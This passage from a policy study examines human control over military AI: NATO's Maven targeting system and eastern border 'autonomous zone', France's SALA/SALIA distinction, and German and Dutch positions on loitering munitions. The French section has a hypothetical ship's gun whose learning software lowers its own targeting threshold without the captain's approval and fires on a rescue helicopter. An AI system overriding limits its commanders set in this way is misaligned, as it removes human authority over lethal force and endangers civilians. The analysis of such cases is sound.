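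The simulation left out some of the difficulty of real operations. It could not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand, for instance by telling participants that an airfield had closed. They watched for hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs) and saw none. The publicly reported conditions do not include an enemy feeding the software false data, which a NATO headquarters would face. The Air Force has continued the series. Henley (2026) reported in September on a further two-week experiment in which a member of the US Space Force led the operational crew.

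### Maven Smart System NATO

While experiments like these were still under way, NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data company, on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system serves Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. It reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, adds that it received full security accreditation for classified networks and that staff may now use it for missions as well as exercises.

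Maven began as an American project to pick out objects in drone video. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, describes a map that shows users aircraft movements, supplies and ships, with yellow boxes marking potential targets and blue boxes marking friendly forces and no-strike zones. When a person decides to fire, the system can send that decision directly to a weapon. By 2026 it could combine more than 150 sources of data. NATO's version may not have every American feature, but the attraction for a targeting staff is clear, because an officer can compare on one screen information that might otherwise be spread across a dozen systems.

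Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, told a conference in Brussels, "We're drowning with data, but we're starving for wisdom and strategic insight." AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* presents the system as a source of "human-machine teamed decision-making advantage". By the study's standard, much of this is ordinary automation, because collecting data on one map does not require the machine and the staff to adapt to each other, though the automation could still be the most useful part.

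NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, says that "human judgment remains the ultimate authority" in a project called Next Generation Targeting. The project would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 and cut the time from information to decision by more than half.

That authority applies mainly to the 1,000 targets on the list. If the software wrongly discarded 1 per cent of the other 9,000, it would hide 90 real threats from the people meant to have the final say. Reviewing the list at four minutes per target would also take about 67 hours of officers' time.

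Critics worry that commanders will choose shorter reviews. Jessica Dorsey, a Dutch university lecturer, called Maven's speed worrying and pointed to the 2026 American and Israeli attack on Iran, which hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026). The average of one target every 69 seconds shows how quickly a large campaign uses up review time, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier.

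Palantir leaves decisions about review to its customers. Louis Mosley, one of its executives, said it is up to the armed forces to set the rules on who makes which decision, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, a summary of a BBC report. Mosley is right that a software company should not decide who may order a strike. But Palantir affects how well officers can review one, because its designers choose what the screen shows first and how many clicks it takes to see the evidence.

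There is also little public evidence that AI makes targeting more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) investigated early American use of Maven's AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, since changes in the number of strikes or in the rules for launching them could have had the same effect. The AI of that period was also much weaker than today's. The finding is best read as a reason for NATO to record civilian harm and mistaken targets from the start, so that it can tell whether its own version helps.

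### A border zone for machines

The same data will support NATO's plans for its border with Russia and Belarus. General Christopher Donahue, who commands the US Army in Europe and Africa, announced the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line in July 2025. Army Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new eastern flank deterrence* (2025) describes standardised data systems, common launchers and cloud-based coordination. Officials now usually call the plan the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, and it has come to include a way of fighting as well as a geographic area.

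NATO's eastern deterrence strategy includes an "autonomous zone" near the border in which only uncrewed systems would operate at the start of a war. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command explained the idea in C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026). Soldiers would stay further back while machines took the early losses. Drones and ground robots would work with linked sensors and long-range weapons to find and hit an invading force. Gent said this was needed now, and cited press reports that Ukraine had captured a position in April using only uncrewed systems.

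*Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026), written from within the American corps that is helping to develop the plan, describes cheap uncrewed systems that would force an attacker to either use expensive missiles on them or leave its own troops exposed. AI-enabled sensors would quickly direct artillery and other weapons towards threats.

NATO is still working out how deep the zone should be, and the depth will vary with the terrain. In parts of Ukraine, the equivalent area reaches 15 kilometres or more from the front. A belt of that depth along the 3,500-kilometre border would cover 52,500 square kilometres, an area larger than Estonia. People live in much of that area, so a zone without allied soldiers would still contain civilians who had not left, and perhaps enemy soldiers trying to surrender. The machines would need to tell these people from combatants as well as find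 vehicles.

Brigadier General Thomas Löwin, a German officer at NATO, said that humans would still decide on any use of weapons, according to Particle News' *NATO details Eastern Flank Deterrence Line with unmanned defensive zone*. Major Ben Schiff, the American product manager for the network that connects the sensors and weapons, said in TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* that people decide what a drone does but need not fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". The same article states that a human operator has the final say on whether a drone strikes.

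Gent's account is less clear-cut. The aim is for sensors in one country to trigger weapons and other "effectors" in another. Gent said a remaining obstacle is that NATO countries differ in the permission they give autonomous sensors to fire them. This obstacle would hardly exist if every country insisted on a human decision for every shot. Most likely, Löwin and Schiff were describing the general rule, and some governments allow or are considering exceptions, especially against drones.

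Suppose a Lithuanian radar detects a drone heading for Latvia, and the nearest interceptor is Latvian. If Lithuania allowed automatic firing and Latvia required an officer's approval, the network would need a way to determine which rule applied. The country that owns the interceptor has a good claim to decide, since its government would be accountable for the shot. Gent noted that even in peacetime, officers have to consider where a drone might land if they shoot it down. But if Latvia's rule applied, the warning would have to include enough evidence for a Latvian officer who has never seen the Lithuanian radar to judge it.

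An officer often has time to check each target before approving fire, since a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 200 seconds to cover ten kilometres. But if 20 drones arrive together, the officer may have to approve them as a group, or permit automatic fire in one area of sky for ten minutes. Both are human decisions, but neither includes the check of each target that the phrase "final say" suggests.

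NATO expects an initial counter-drone capability in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). The first group of eight countries includes Latvia, which hosted trials in October to test whether equipment from different suppliers could work together.

### When the machine ranks the options

Saylam and colleagues wanted staff who could supervise and challenge their machines. Software that ranks options makes this harder, even when it works well, because an officer tends to read the first option most carefully and judge the others against it. If the first option looks sound, the officer may not read as far as the fourth.

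Automation bias grows as the software improves. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, cites research by Zerilli and colleagues arguing that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. The DASH percentages, combined with invented detection rates for the officers, can illustrate the effect. Out of 100 plans, software that is 70 per cent valid produces 30 bad ones. Officers who constantly see mistakes stay alert and might catch 90 per cent of them, so three get through. Software that is 97 per cent valid produces three bad plans. If officers have grown used to success and catch only one in five, an average of 2.4 get through, which is only slightly fewer than before even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

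The better software is still better on these figures, so "most dangerous" is too strong as a general rule. It fits cases where the rare mistakes are also the worst. For example, software might handle a thousand routine targets correctly and fail on a hospital that moved into a former barracks last week.

A ranking can also mislead an officer without containing any mistake. Suppose the software scores two plans out of ten for speed and for safety to civilians:

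| | Speed | Safety | Score if speed counts for 60% | Score if speed counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Plan B | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

If software scores two strike plans on speed and risk to civilians, Plan A might rank first when speed counts for 60 per cent of the score, and Plan B when the two criteria count equally. Both plans are valid and all the scores may be accurate. An officer who checks Plan A for errors will find none and approve it, without knowing that someone else has already decided how much extra risk to civilians to accept for a faster strike. The commander should set the weights, and the screen should show when a small change in them would put a different plan first.

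Some current practice follows the study's advice quite well. Blanco reports that an American artillery battalion in Europe has been trying to use a language model to find blind spots in its plans. The officers write the plan first and then use the model to criticise it, so they have to think before they see its answer. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs the alliance's largest exercises, began training selected staff on Maven in August 2025. Latvian soldiers have tested ground robots in the field rather than in a laboratory.

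The advice on over-alignment is harder to reconcile with the plans. Adamowski (2026), in *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*, quotes the American general Christopher Norrie as wanting "one kill web, nation-to-nation". A shared network lets two countries detect a threat that each might miss with only half the information. But if the software mislabels a convoy of buses as missile carriers, every headquarters may see the same error and take the others' agreement as confirmation. France and Germany have opted out of Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), and France has built its own system, Arcadia. They appear to be more concerned about dependence on an American supplier than about automation bias. Still, a separate system could provide the outside check that the study recommends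 if officers regularly compared its results with Maven's.

Dependence on Maven could also weaken staff skills. Mosley said in October 2026 that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch NATO's system off. Even if that is true, an enemy could cut the cables or jam the links, and a staff that had planned with Maven every day for three years might struggle to plan without it. NATO could test this by turning the system off for a day during a large exercise.

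## France's Man-Machine Teaming programme and its line on lethal autonomy

France began its work on human-machine teaming with fighter aircraft. In early 2018 its arms procurement agency, the DGA, had two French companies study how an aircraft's software could share work with the crew. In 2021 a defence ethics committee addressed the separate issue of how far a weapon may act by itself, and proposed a dividing line that the French still use.

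### A cockpit that shares the work

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, launched the Man-Machine Teaming study on 16 March 2018 at the headquarters of Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter. Dassault led the work, and the electronics company Thales was responsible for the sensors and the interface between crew and aircraft. According to Dassault Aviation's *Launch of the Man Machine Teaming advanced study programme* (2018), the study would run for three years and cover three themes: future cockpits and autonomous systems, machine learning and decision-making autonomy, and sensors that learn. The companies did not mention a budget in their announcement.

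The central concept was a "cognitive air system", in which aircraft would do more by themselves while the human was "constantly maintained in the decision loop". For example, if a Rafale pilot flying with two drones detected an unknown radar, the sensors might retune themselves to locate it, and the software might move one drone to safety and offer the pilot two routes around the threat. The pilot would then choose a route and decide whether to attack. Such a system resembles the "associate" that NATO researchers describe. The announcement did not specify which decisions would involve the human.

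Dassault Aviation had worked on man-machine teaming since 2016 through a research chair at ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school. The company lists the chair's main subjects as neuro-ergonomics (how the brain copes with a task), automated decision-making and systems engineering.

The programme's results are harder to trace. Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface* describes it as exploring feasibility for the Future Combat Air System, a planned family of crewed aircraft and drones. An article in the military journal OTH (2020) reproduced a cockpit concept from the study. A concept drawing does not show whether crews would make better decisions, and there is no public sign of a trial testing this.

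Eight years after the programme's launch, senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) were still urging France to start work at once on drones that fight alongside crewed aircraft. In their report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, they also noted that a lack of money had delayed a planned stealth combat drone. The programme may have produced good ideas that the ministry could not afford to build.

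### A national project with an English name

Dassault Aviation's French announcement, *Lancement du PEA MMT* (2018), uses the English name "Man-Machine-Teaming". The name suggests that the sponsors knew the American debate, but at the launch they emphasised French industry and mentioned neither the Third Offset nor centaurs. Parly met representatives of about a hundred start-ups, smaller firms and laboratories, and Dassault said the aim was "sovereign capabilities", which usually means technology that France can build and maintain without a foreign supplier.

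A press release is weak evidence of where engineers get their ideas, and outside government the American influence was openly acknowledged. *Human Machine Teaming and the Future of Air Operations* (2021), a study from the Paris research institute Ifri, cites the "centaur" approach as showing that people and machines have more potential together than separately. But the Pentagon wanted teaming to restore a military lead, whereas French officials and companies presented it mainly as a way to keep France able to build its own combat aircraft.

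### SALA and SALIA

In January 2020 Parly asked a new defence ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, for advice on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 18 members included retired generals, lawyers, academics and engineers. The committee delivered its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* in April 2021. Its advice does not bind the ministry.

The committee warned that words such as "autonomous" and "intelligence" are misleading when applied to machines. It wrote that a weapon is a thing and so cannot bear responsibility, and it put "teammates" in quotation marks when describing robots the Army might have by 2030. It clearly favoured seeing machines as tools rather than teammates.

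It then separated two kinds of weapon:

- A **SALA** (*système d'armes létal autonome*) can change its own operating rules, especially those for attacking targets, beyond the limits people have set. It can then act without a commander having assessed the situation.
- A **SALIA** (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*) works within limits that a commander sets after assessing the situation. The commander may let it identify, classify, intercept or attack targets by itself, for a limited time and in a limited area.

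The committee rejected the use, manufacture and export of fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) but accepted, on conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions (SALIA). The French distinction depends on whether a weapon can change its own orders, not on whether a person is in the loop, since a SALIA may attack without anyone approving the individual target.

The conditions come under five headings, which all begin with C in French:

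- **Command.** A commander must set the goal, area, time limit and rules of engagement for every mission. Only the chain of command may change the goal or cancel the mission, and it must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. One SALIA may not give another a mission that exceeds the original limits.
- **Control of risks.** The ministry must validate the autonomous functions before the weapon enters service and throughout its life, using reports from the units that operate it.
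- **Compliance.** Lawyers must check the weapon against the law at each stage of its life, including after changes to its functions.
- **Knowledge.** Commanders and operators must keep training and learn the weapon's limits, so that they do not trust it blindly.
- **Confidence.** Engineers must qualify the critical functions, France must keep command of the technology behind them, and the ministry must record who is responsible for what.

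The committee also asked for mechanisms to guarantee human control, such as a recall order or self-destruction if the link fails. It wanted an emergency off switch only where appropriate.

### One gun on both sides of the line

The committee used the Phalanx gun as an example of a weapon that already attacks without human intervention. Suppose a captain orders a similar gun to fire, for the next six hours, at anything that comes within two kilometres at more than 200 metres a second. A missile arrives at 300 metres a second, and the gun shoots it down before anyone can react. The gun is a SALIA because the captain assessed the situation and set the limits within which it fired.

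Suppose the gun's software can learn during the mission. After a slow drone hits a nearby ship, the software lowers its own speed threshold to 40 metres a second. An hour later, the gun fires at a rescue helicopter approaching at 70 metres a second. The gun is now a SALA because it changed one of its targeting rules without the captain's approval. If the software had suggested the new threshold and the captain had approved it, the gun would have remained a SALIA, although the helicopter would have been in just as much danger.

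The gun is harder to classify if the captain's original order lets the software choose any threshold between 40 and 200. The software makes the same change and the gun hits the same helicopter, but the software has stayed within its limits. By the committee's definition the gun is probably a SALIA, and the captain is to blame for setting such wide limits. The distinction helps to establish who is responsible, but it protects the helicopter only if the limits are tight. The committee set no maximum for the time, the area or the amount a weapon may adjust by itself. It did advise leaving additional learning until after the mission so that engineers can check the data first, which would have prevented the change in the learning version.

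### Why France refuses SALA

The official reasoning starts from a French constitutional principle that the president and government must be free to decide how to use the armed forces. The committee argued that a weapon able to change its own rules would break the chain of command that carries their decisions to the battlefield. It also treated human responsibility as a principle with no exceptions. Courts can try an officer who gave an unlawful order or a soldier who carried it out, but not a weapon.

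The committee added that SALA could not be guaranteed to comply with humanitarian law. A soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's face has to judge each case in context, and the committee doubted that programmers could encode this judgement. It also thought that letting a machine decide whether to open fire would offend soldiers' sense of honour and could cause an identity crisis in the forces.

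The armed forces also had a practical reason to reject fully autonomous lethal weapons. A 2020 report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that such weapons had no operational value for them. Under the heading "Ni Rambo, ni Terminator", it explained that a commander wants neither a soldier nor a machine that ignores orders. ActuIA reported that the ministry responded to the committee's opinion in 2021 by condemning "any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapon systems".

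These arguments are strong against a weapon that rewrites its orders, but much weaker against a SALIA, whose attacks all follow from somebody's order. If French commanders would not want a SALA anyway, they lose little by refusing to have one.

### A weapon that does not exist

The main objection to France's refusal of "fully autonomous" lethal weapons is that it defines the term too narrowly to rule out any real weapon. At the UN talks in 2019, France reserved the term for systems that can alter their own mission without human approval and use lethal force without human control or supervision. The committee acknowledged that this describes an extreme case and that no such system existed. Britain's 2018 definition also let the government renounce a weapon that nobody could build.

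Other definitions would cover much more. The 2020 report by two members of parliament defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and attack a target alone in a changing environment. According to the report, major military powers, including France, prefer a narrow definition, while campaigners prefer a broad one. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, started from the Red Cross's definition, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. By that definition, every version of the ship's gun is an autonomous weapon, including the one that only shot down a missile.

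The committee also recorded some experts' objection that a machine that modifies its own programming is a contradiction in terms, because people must have programmed the ability to do so. The committee similarly wrote that humans set a machine's rules, including any rule that lets it depart from the others. A ministry could therefore describe almost any learning weapon as following its instructions. De Rochegonde (2022) writes in *Deus ex machina* that French doctrine grades autonomy function by function along a continuum, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's view that SALA and SALIA differ in kind.

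The committee replied that the difference cannot depend only on people using a weapon properly. It admitted that a commander might occasionally see an advantage in letting a weapon exceed its limits. It therefore wanted technical or organisational guarantees, such as certification or a design that prevents the weapon from changing those limits. For example, engineers could lock the gun's speed threshold so that only the captain can alter it, and an inspector could test the lock.

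This reply makes the ban on SALA more useful because it gives designers something specific to prevent. It does not answer the complaint that weapons which choose their own targets remain allowed. The safeguards for those weapons are the five conditions, and the ministry decides how strictly to apply them.

### How the line looks in 2026

Le Gleut and colleagues interpreted SALIA broadly. They placed the human "on the loop", able to stop the weapon, but they also counted fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can redirect, as existing SALIA. On that reading, limits set in advance are enough for a weapon to qualify, even if nobody can intervene later.

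The senators wanted France to accept increasingly autonomous systems for defence and to keep every field of research open for that purpose, because drones may arrive too fast or in numbers too great for people to handle. Their report is not government policy, but official thinking has moved in a similar direction. They cited a January 2025 opinion in which the ethics committee expected mass attacks to require more automation. They also reported that France prefers the term "appropriate" human control to "meaningful" human control, which it considers less practical. The French wording is closer to the American standard.

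The 2021 opinion did not cover software that only advises people. In 2025 the Comité d'éthique de la défense took up military AI more broadly, with nine principles and 12 recommendations. The wider scope matters because France is developing Arcadia, its counterpart to the Maven targeting system, through a consortium of Mistral AI, Thales, Safran.AI and Airbus. The senators cited reports that blamed Maven for targeting errors behind the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, though they did not judge who was responsible. If the reports are right, bad data in a decision aid may have led to many deaths without the use of a SALA.

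The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, now has much of the responsibility for making such systems safe. The ministry created it in May 2024 to speed up the use of AI and keep the technology under French control. AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026 and expected more than 300 by 2027. Its supercomputer for classified work is called ASGARD, but is unrelated to the British targeting project of the same name. One of its teams, SANGRIA, assesses algorithms before they go into military systems and examines how people will supervise the whole system and take back control. AMIAD told the senators that it still collected much of its data by hand, sometimes by sending staff to fetch it.

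### Pendragon

AMIAD and the Army's future combat command are jointly building Pendragon, which is meant to become France's first robotic combat unit by 2027. The ministry described it to the senators as an experiment with about 20 air and ground machines that cooperate autonomously. ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, a summary of a report in *Le Point*, instead lists 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones. Some robots would carry supplies, and others could carry machine guns or heat-seeking missiles.

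The most ambitious part is the software that would direct the machines. AMIAD wants it to reason about tactics by itself and revise its plan in real time. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists running Pendragon among the uses of the ministry's partnership with Mistral, along with drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions. AMIAD also expects the software to propose tactics not found in current doctrine. Officers normally judge plans against doctrine, so they may struggle to tell an original plan from a bad one.

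The Army has shown individual robots so far. On 14 January 2026 it began a new round of trials at the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan academy with Hermione, a hydrogen-powered ground vehicle, according to Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026). Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026) reported that in July the Army showed another robot nearby and described Pendragon as the next move rather than a copy of Ukrainian practice. These events do not show that a mixed group can fight under the direction of its software. In *Espoirs et limites de la robotique de combat terrestre*, Boyard, a retired general who commanded the Franco-German brigade, doubts that ground robot formations will fight autonomously soon. Funding covers the current experiments, but the senators found that nobody had settled what would follow them after 2027.

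According to French press coverage summarised in *French Army Develops Autonomous AI Combat Robots, Raising Future Risks* (2025), only humans will decide to fire. This promise is stricter than the SALIA conditions, which would let a commander delegate an attack within set limits. The Army could therefore relax it later without fielding SALA.

The size of the unit will affect how easy the promise is to keep, because a person has to consider each request to fire. If four people run 20 machines, each has five, close to the four or five systems in the British trials. If the same four people ran 12 robots and 60 drones, each would have 18.

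Jamming would also make the promise harder to keep, as it did for the armed robot in the tunnel. A robot that lost its link would have to hold its fire, whereas under the SALIA conditions an officer could have authorised it beforehand to attack armed positions in a particular wood for the next hour. Pendragon's designers want its machines to navigate without satellite signals, so they expect heavy jamming, which will give commanders a strong military reason to ask for the power to authorise such attacks in advance.

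## Where Germany and the Netherlands place human control

Germany and the Netherlands want people to control their weapons, and both support an international ban on fully autonomous ones. But people can exercise control at many points, from writing a weapon's software to watching it dive at a tank, and neither government has settled which points matter most. Dutch advisers have argued openly that control before launch can be enough. German policy seems to allow much the same, though not explicitly.

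### What Germany rejects

The coalition that took office in Germany in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" removed from human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. Members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, said an earlier government had wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons in general, and complained that the newer wording left a lot of room for interpretation. Their complaint was reasonable, because a drone that an officer can switch off is not completely removed from human control. The same is arguably true of a drone that nobody can switch off, if an officer chose where it would search.

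The next coalition agreed in April 2025 to make it easier to introduce AI and uncrewed systems, including ones that can fight (dpa-AFX, 2025). The German government set out its position on control in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a written answer to parliament that distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government rejects only fully autonomous weapons. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions, but the answer does not specify how much human control they need or when they need it.

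In another question to the government, opposition members of the Bundestag argued that whether a weapon lies outside any framework of human control is a philosophical issue, not a technical one. This is only partly right, because engineers can test whether a radio command stops a munition, though someone must first decide whether control means being able to stop it.

The German parliament also has some control. The government pointed out that every armed deployment needs a mandate from the Bundestag, and that this mandate sets the framework for the operation and so influences the rules of engagement. When members asked who would be responsible if a software error led a weapon to attack civilians, the government replied that it could assess only specific cases.

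The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, has complained that Germany lacks an up-to-date and binding strategy for using autonomous weapons. The defence ministry now has a concept for AI in general, which includes instructions on using AI lawfully and responsibly.

### Releasing weapons by area and time

The German Army (2019) was more specific in a position paper on AI in land forces. The paper opens with a fictional battle in which Lieutenant Colonel Fuchs is defending an electrical substation. A company with 20,000 small drones comes to help, and Fuchs uses part of one swarm to form a barrier. When enemy vehicles drive into it, several hundred drones rise within seconds, destroy the vehicles' sensors and mark the vehicles for other weapons. Fuchs decides to set up the barrier but does not choose which vehicles the drones attack.

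The Army expected this to be normal in very intense fighting, when AI would have to match weapons to targets in fractions of a second. A commander would still release the weapons, but for "space-time windows" instead of against individual targets. If a window covers a stretch of road for ten minutes and 12 vehicles drive along it, the software makes 12 targeting decisions under the commander's single decision to release weapons.

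Elsewhere in the paper, the Army insisted that people must keep the power to decide over life and death, and adopted a "principle of effective human control". The two passages are compatible only if opening the window counts as the decision over life and death. The Army also expected enemies to disrupt communications almost constantly at critical moments, so a commander who opened a window might be unable to close it early.

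The paper defines a lethal autonomous weapon narrowly, as one that is designed mainly to use lethal force against people and that assesses, decides, acts and learns without any human influence. The German Army explicitly excluded weapons meant mainly for use against objects such as aircraft, tanks and ships. A munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself would therefore fall outside the definition, even though it could kill their crews. The exclusion makes some sense as a way to protect civilians, who are rarely inside tanks, but it has little to do with how much control anyone has over the munition.

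### Better software and better soldiers

Some German work has tried to help people keep up with machines. In 2019 Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert panel on the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, which Germany planned with France and Spain. The panel, whose advice did not bind the governments, wanted engineers to build ethical and legal requirements into the system from the start. One test case was software that helps a crew recognise enemy air defences. If a drone labels a truck as a missile launcher, for example, the crew might see the picture, the software's confidence and the features that led to the label. Choices about what to show the crew affect how informed a pilot's decision can be, but designers make them years before the flight.

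A 2021 study by Germany and the UK, *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, encouraged planners to think of the person as a "platform", much as they think of a ship or an aircraft. Forces could then improve the person with anything from better sleep and exoskeletons to drugs, brain implants and, in the longer term, genetic engineering. The Bundeswehr's planning office wrote the study with DCDC, the British think tank behind the 2018 teaming note. The study explored possibilities and did not set policy for either country.

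Augmentation appeals to people worried about human control because many of the difficulties come from tired, bored or overloaded operators. A drug that kept an operator alert through the tenth hour of a watch might prevent some mistakes, but it would not help if the enemy had cut the link or the software had hidden the evidence. Augmentation could also reverse the approach DCDC wanted in 2018, in which designers build jobs around what people do well. A ministry that can alter its operators may be tempted to leave a badly designed job as it is.

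### Germany buys loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and can circle over an area until it finds a target, then dive into the target. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first large German order, worth about €540 million and split between Helsing and Stark. The government planned to buy tens of thousands in total, according to dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). The first are meant for the German brigade in Lithuania, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026). In April the committee approved a third type. According to Janes, it can fly for 70 minutes and watch a target until it attacks.

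Parliament imposed conditions, but those reported in the press were about money. The original contracts could have grown to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to DroneXL (2026). Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement* explains that the committee capped each supplier at €1 billion and told the ministry to report back before buying more. Shortly before the vote, IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist group, complained that there was hardly any political debate about whether to buy attack drones, only about whether they worked.

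Stark's munition, the Virtus, missed both its targets in a British exercise in Kenya in late 2025 and had failed twice in a German evaluation a few days earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post. A munition with a true success rate of 50 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of failing four times in a row. Stark (2026) says that the munition proved accurate and reliable in extensive tests with the Bundeswehr. Full deliveries depend on its passing a qualification process. Accuracy affects control as well as value for money, because a commander who restricts a munition to one wood cannot rely on that limit if the munition may crash into a neighbouring village.

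The purchases show that Germany's rejection of fully autonomous weapons restricts little. In its 2026 answer, the German government called AI-supported loitering munitions part of an essential deterrent. It could require an operator to approve every dive or let the munition choose a vehicle within limits set before launch, and it could probably describe either as an autonomous function under human control. The contracts or the rules of engagement may well be stricter than the policy, but jamming would make any stricter rule harder to keep, as with France's Pendragon robots.

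### The Dutch wider loop

The Dutch case for human control before launch comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by the AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on foreign policy and international law. The report distinguishes two meanings of "the loop". The *narrow loop* is the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a particular target. The *wider loop* is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, consider the danger to civilians, plan the mission and later assess the result.

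The councils' main example was the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any that match its program. People do not know beforehand which radar it will hit and cannot stop it, so it is outside human control in the narrow loop. But people decide to use it and choose the type of target, the area and the time limit. The councils concluded that the weapon "does not make any decisions" of its own and only carries out rules that people gave it.

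On this view, the commander still makes the crucial decision, but makes it earlier and needs to know more. A rifleman can look at a target before firing, but a commander launching a Harpy has to judge in advance how often its sensors misread a signal, what else in the area might look like a radar, and whether civilians are likely to be nearby. The councils listed three requirements for meaningful human control: a conscious and informed decision, enough information about the target, weapon and setting to comply with the law, and a properly tested weapon with trained users. A commander can meet these requirements before launch, but an operator who presses a button at the last moment, knowing only that it has lit up, does not.

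The Dutch government repeated the wider-loop argument in its response to the report. The defence and foreign ministries also commissioned research by the lawyer Merel Ekelhof. She approached autonomous weapons through the practice of military targeting in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018).

The AIV and CAVV took a stricter position in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022). They now wanted an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, and dropped the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" as unhelpful. They also adopted a five-level scale of autonomy. At level four, a weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort. At level five, which the councils considered unlawful, it does so based on goals set at the planning or activation stage, "without further human involvement".

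That seems to describe the Harpy, but the same report lists it among semi-autonomous weapons, which may be lawful. That category, which the councils borrowed from the French ethics committee, allows a weapon to attack by itself within limits set by a commander. The report does not resolve the conflict between the two classifications.

In their reply, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a step earlier Dutch governments had not been ready to take. But they declined to define meaningful human control because, like British ministers, they thought the right degree of control depended on the setting. They accepted the target, duration and area of an attack as a good basis for regulation. They also wanted any ban to exempt the Goalkeeper gun and the Patriot missile, which the Netherlands relies on for defence.

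### Armed robots in Lithuania

The best-known Dutch experiment with armed robots probably tested human control over firing rather than over the wider decision process. In 2019, the Army's Robot and Autonomous Systems unit, part of the 13th Light Brigade, received two THeMIS tracked robots from the Estonian company Milrem. The unit wanted to find out how uncrewed vehicles could add combat power and reduce the risk to soldiers, according to Shephard Media's *Dutch army receives two THeMIS UGVs*. It later began a two-year programme with another robot (Shephard Media, *Mission Master set for Dutch trials*). It also acquired four more THeMIS vehicles with remote-controlled weapons, which Milrem emphasised would stay under human control, according to Shephard Media's *Estonians and Dutch collaborate to buy THeMIS*.

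Four armed THeMIS ground robots went to Lithuania on 12 September 2022. Stronell (2022) reported that the aim was to develop doctrine for platoons. An operational unit used the robots, and Lieutenant Colonel Sjoerd Mevissen, commander of the robotics unit, stressed that these were not simply tests on a training ground. IFLScience reported that he called the setting "semi-operational" because the Russians were close enough to watch and listen. According to Task & Purpose, the Army presented the deployment as the first known Western operational experiment with armed ground robots.

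The Army does not appear to have published its findings or the rules for opening fire. A person normally aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon, so the robots probably did not choose targets. The trial could have measured how often the radio link failed, how many soldiers each robot kept busy and whether a platoon moved faster or slower with the robots. It could not have tested the assumption behind the wider-loop argument, that a commander can foresee what a weapon will do after launch. In 2024 Milrem demonstrated an armed THeMIS to the US Army and discussed other uses for the robots with the Dutch unit, according to The Defense Post's *Milrem Completes UGV Test for US Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment* (2024).

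### One munition under both policies

Suppose Russia has invaded Lithuania, and allied scouts report air-defence vehicles in a forest 60 kilometres away. At 09:30 a commander decides to launch a loitering munition. It may search 24 square kilometres of forest for up to 45 minutes and attack only tracked air-defence vehicles. Flying at 120 kilometres an hour, it reaches the forest and starts searching at 10:00. At 10:20 its software finds two matching vehicles, and the munition dives at one of them.

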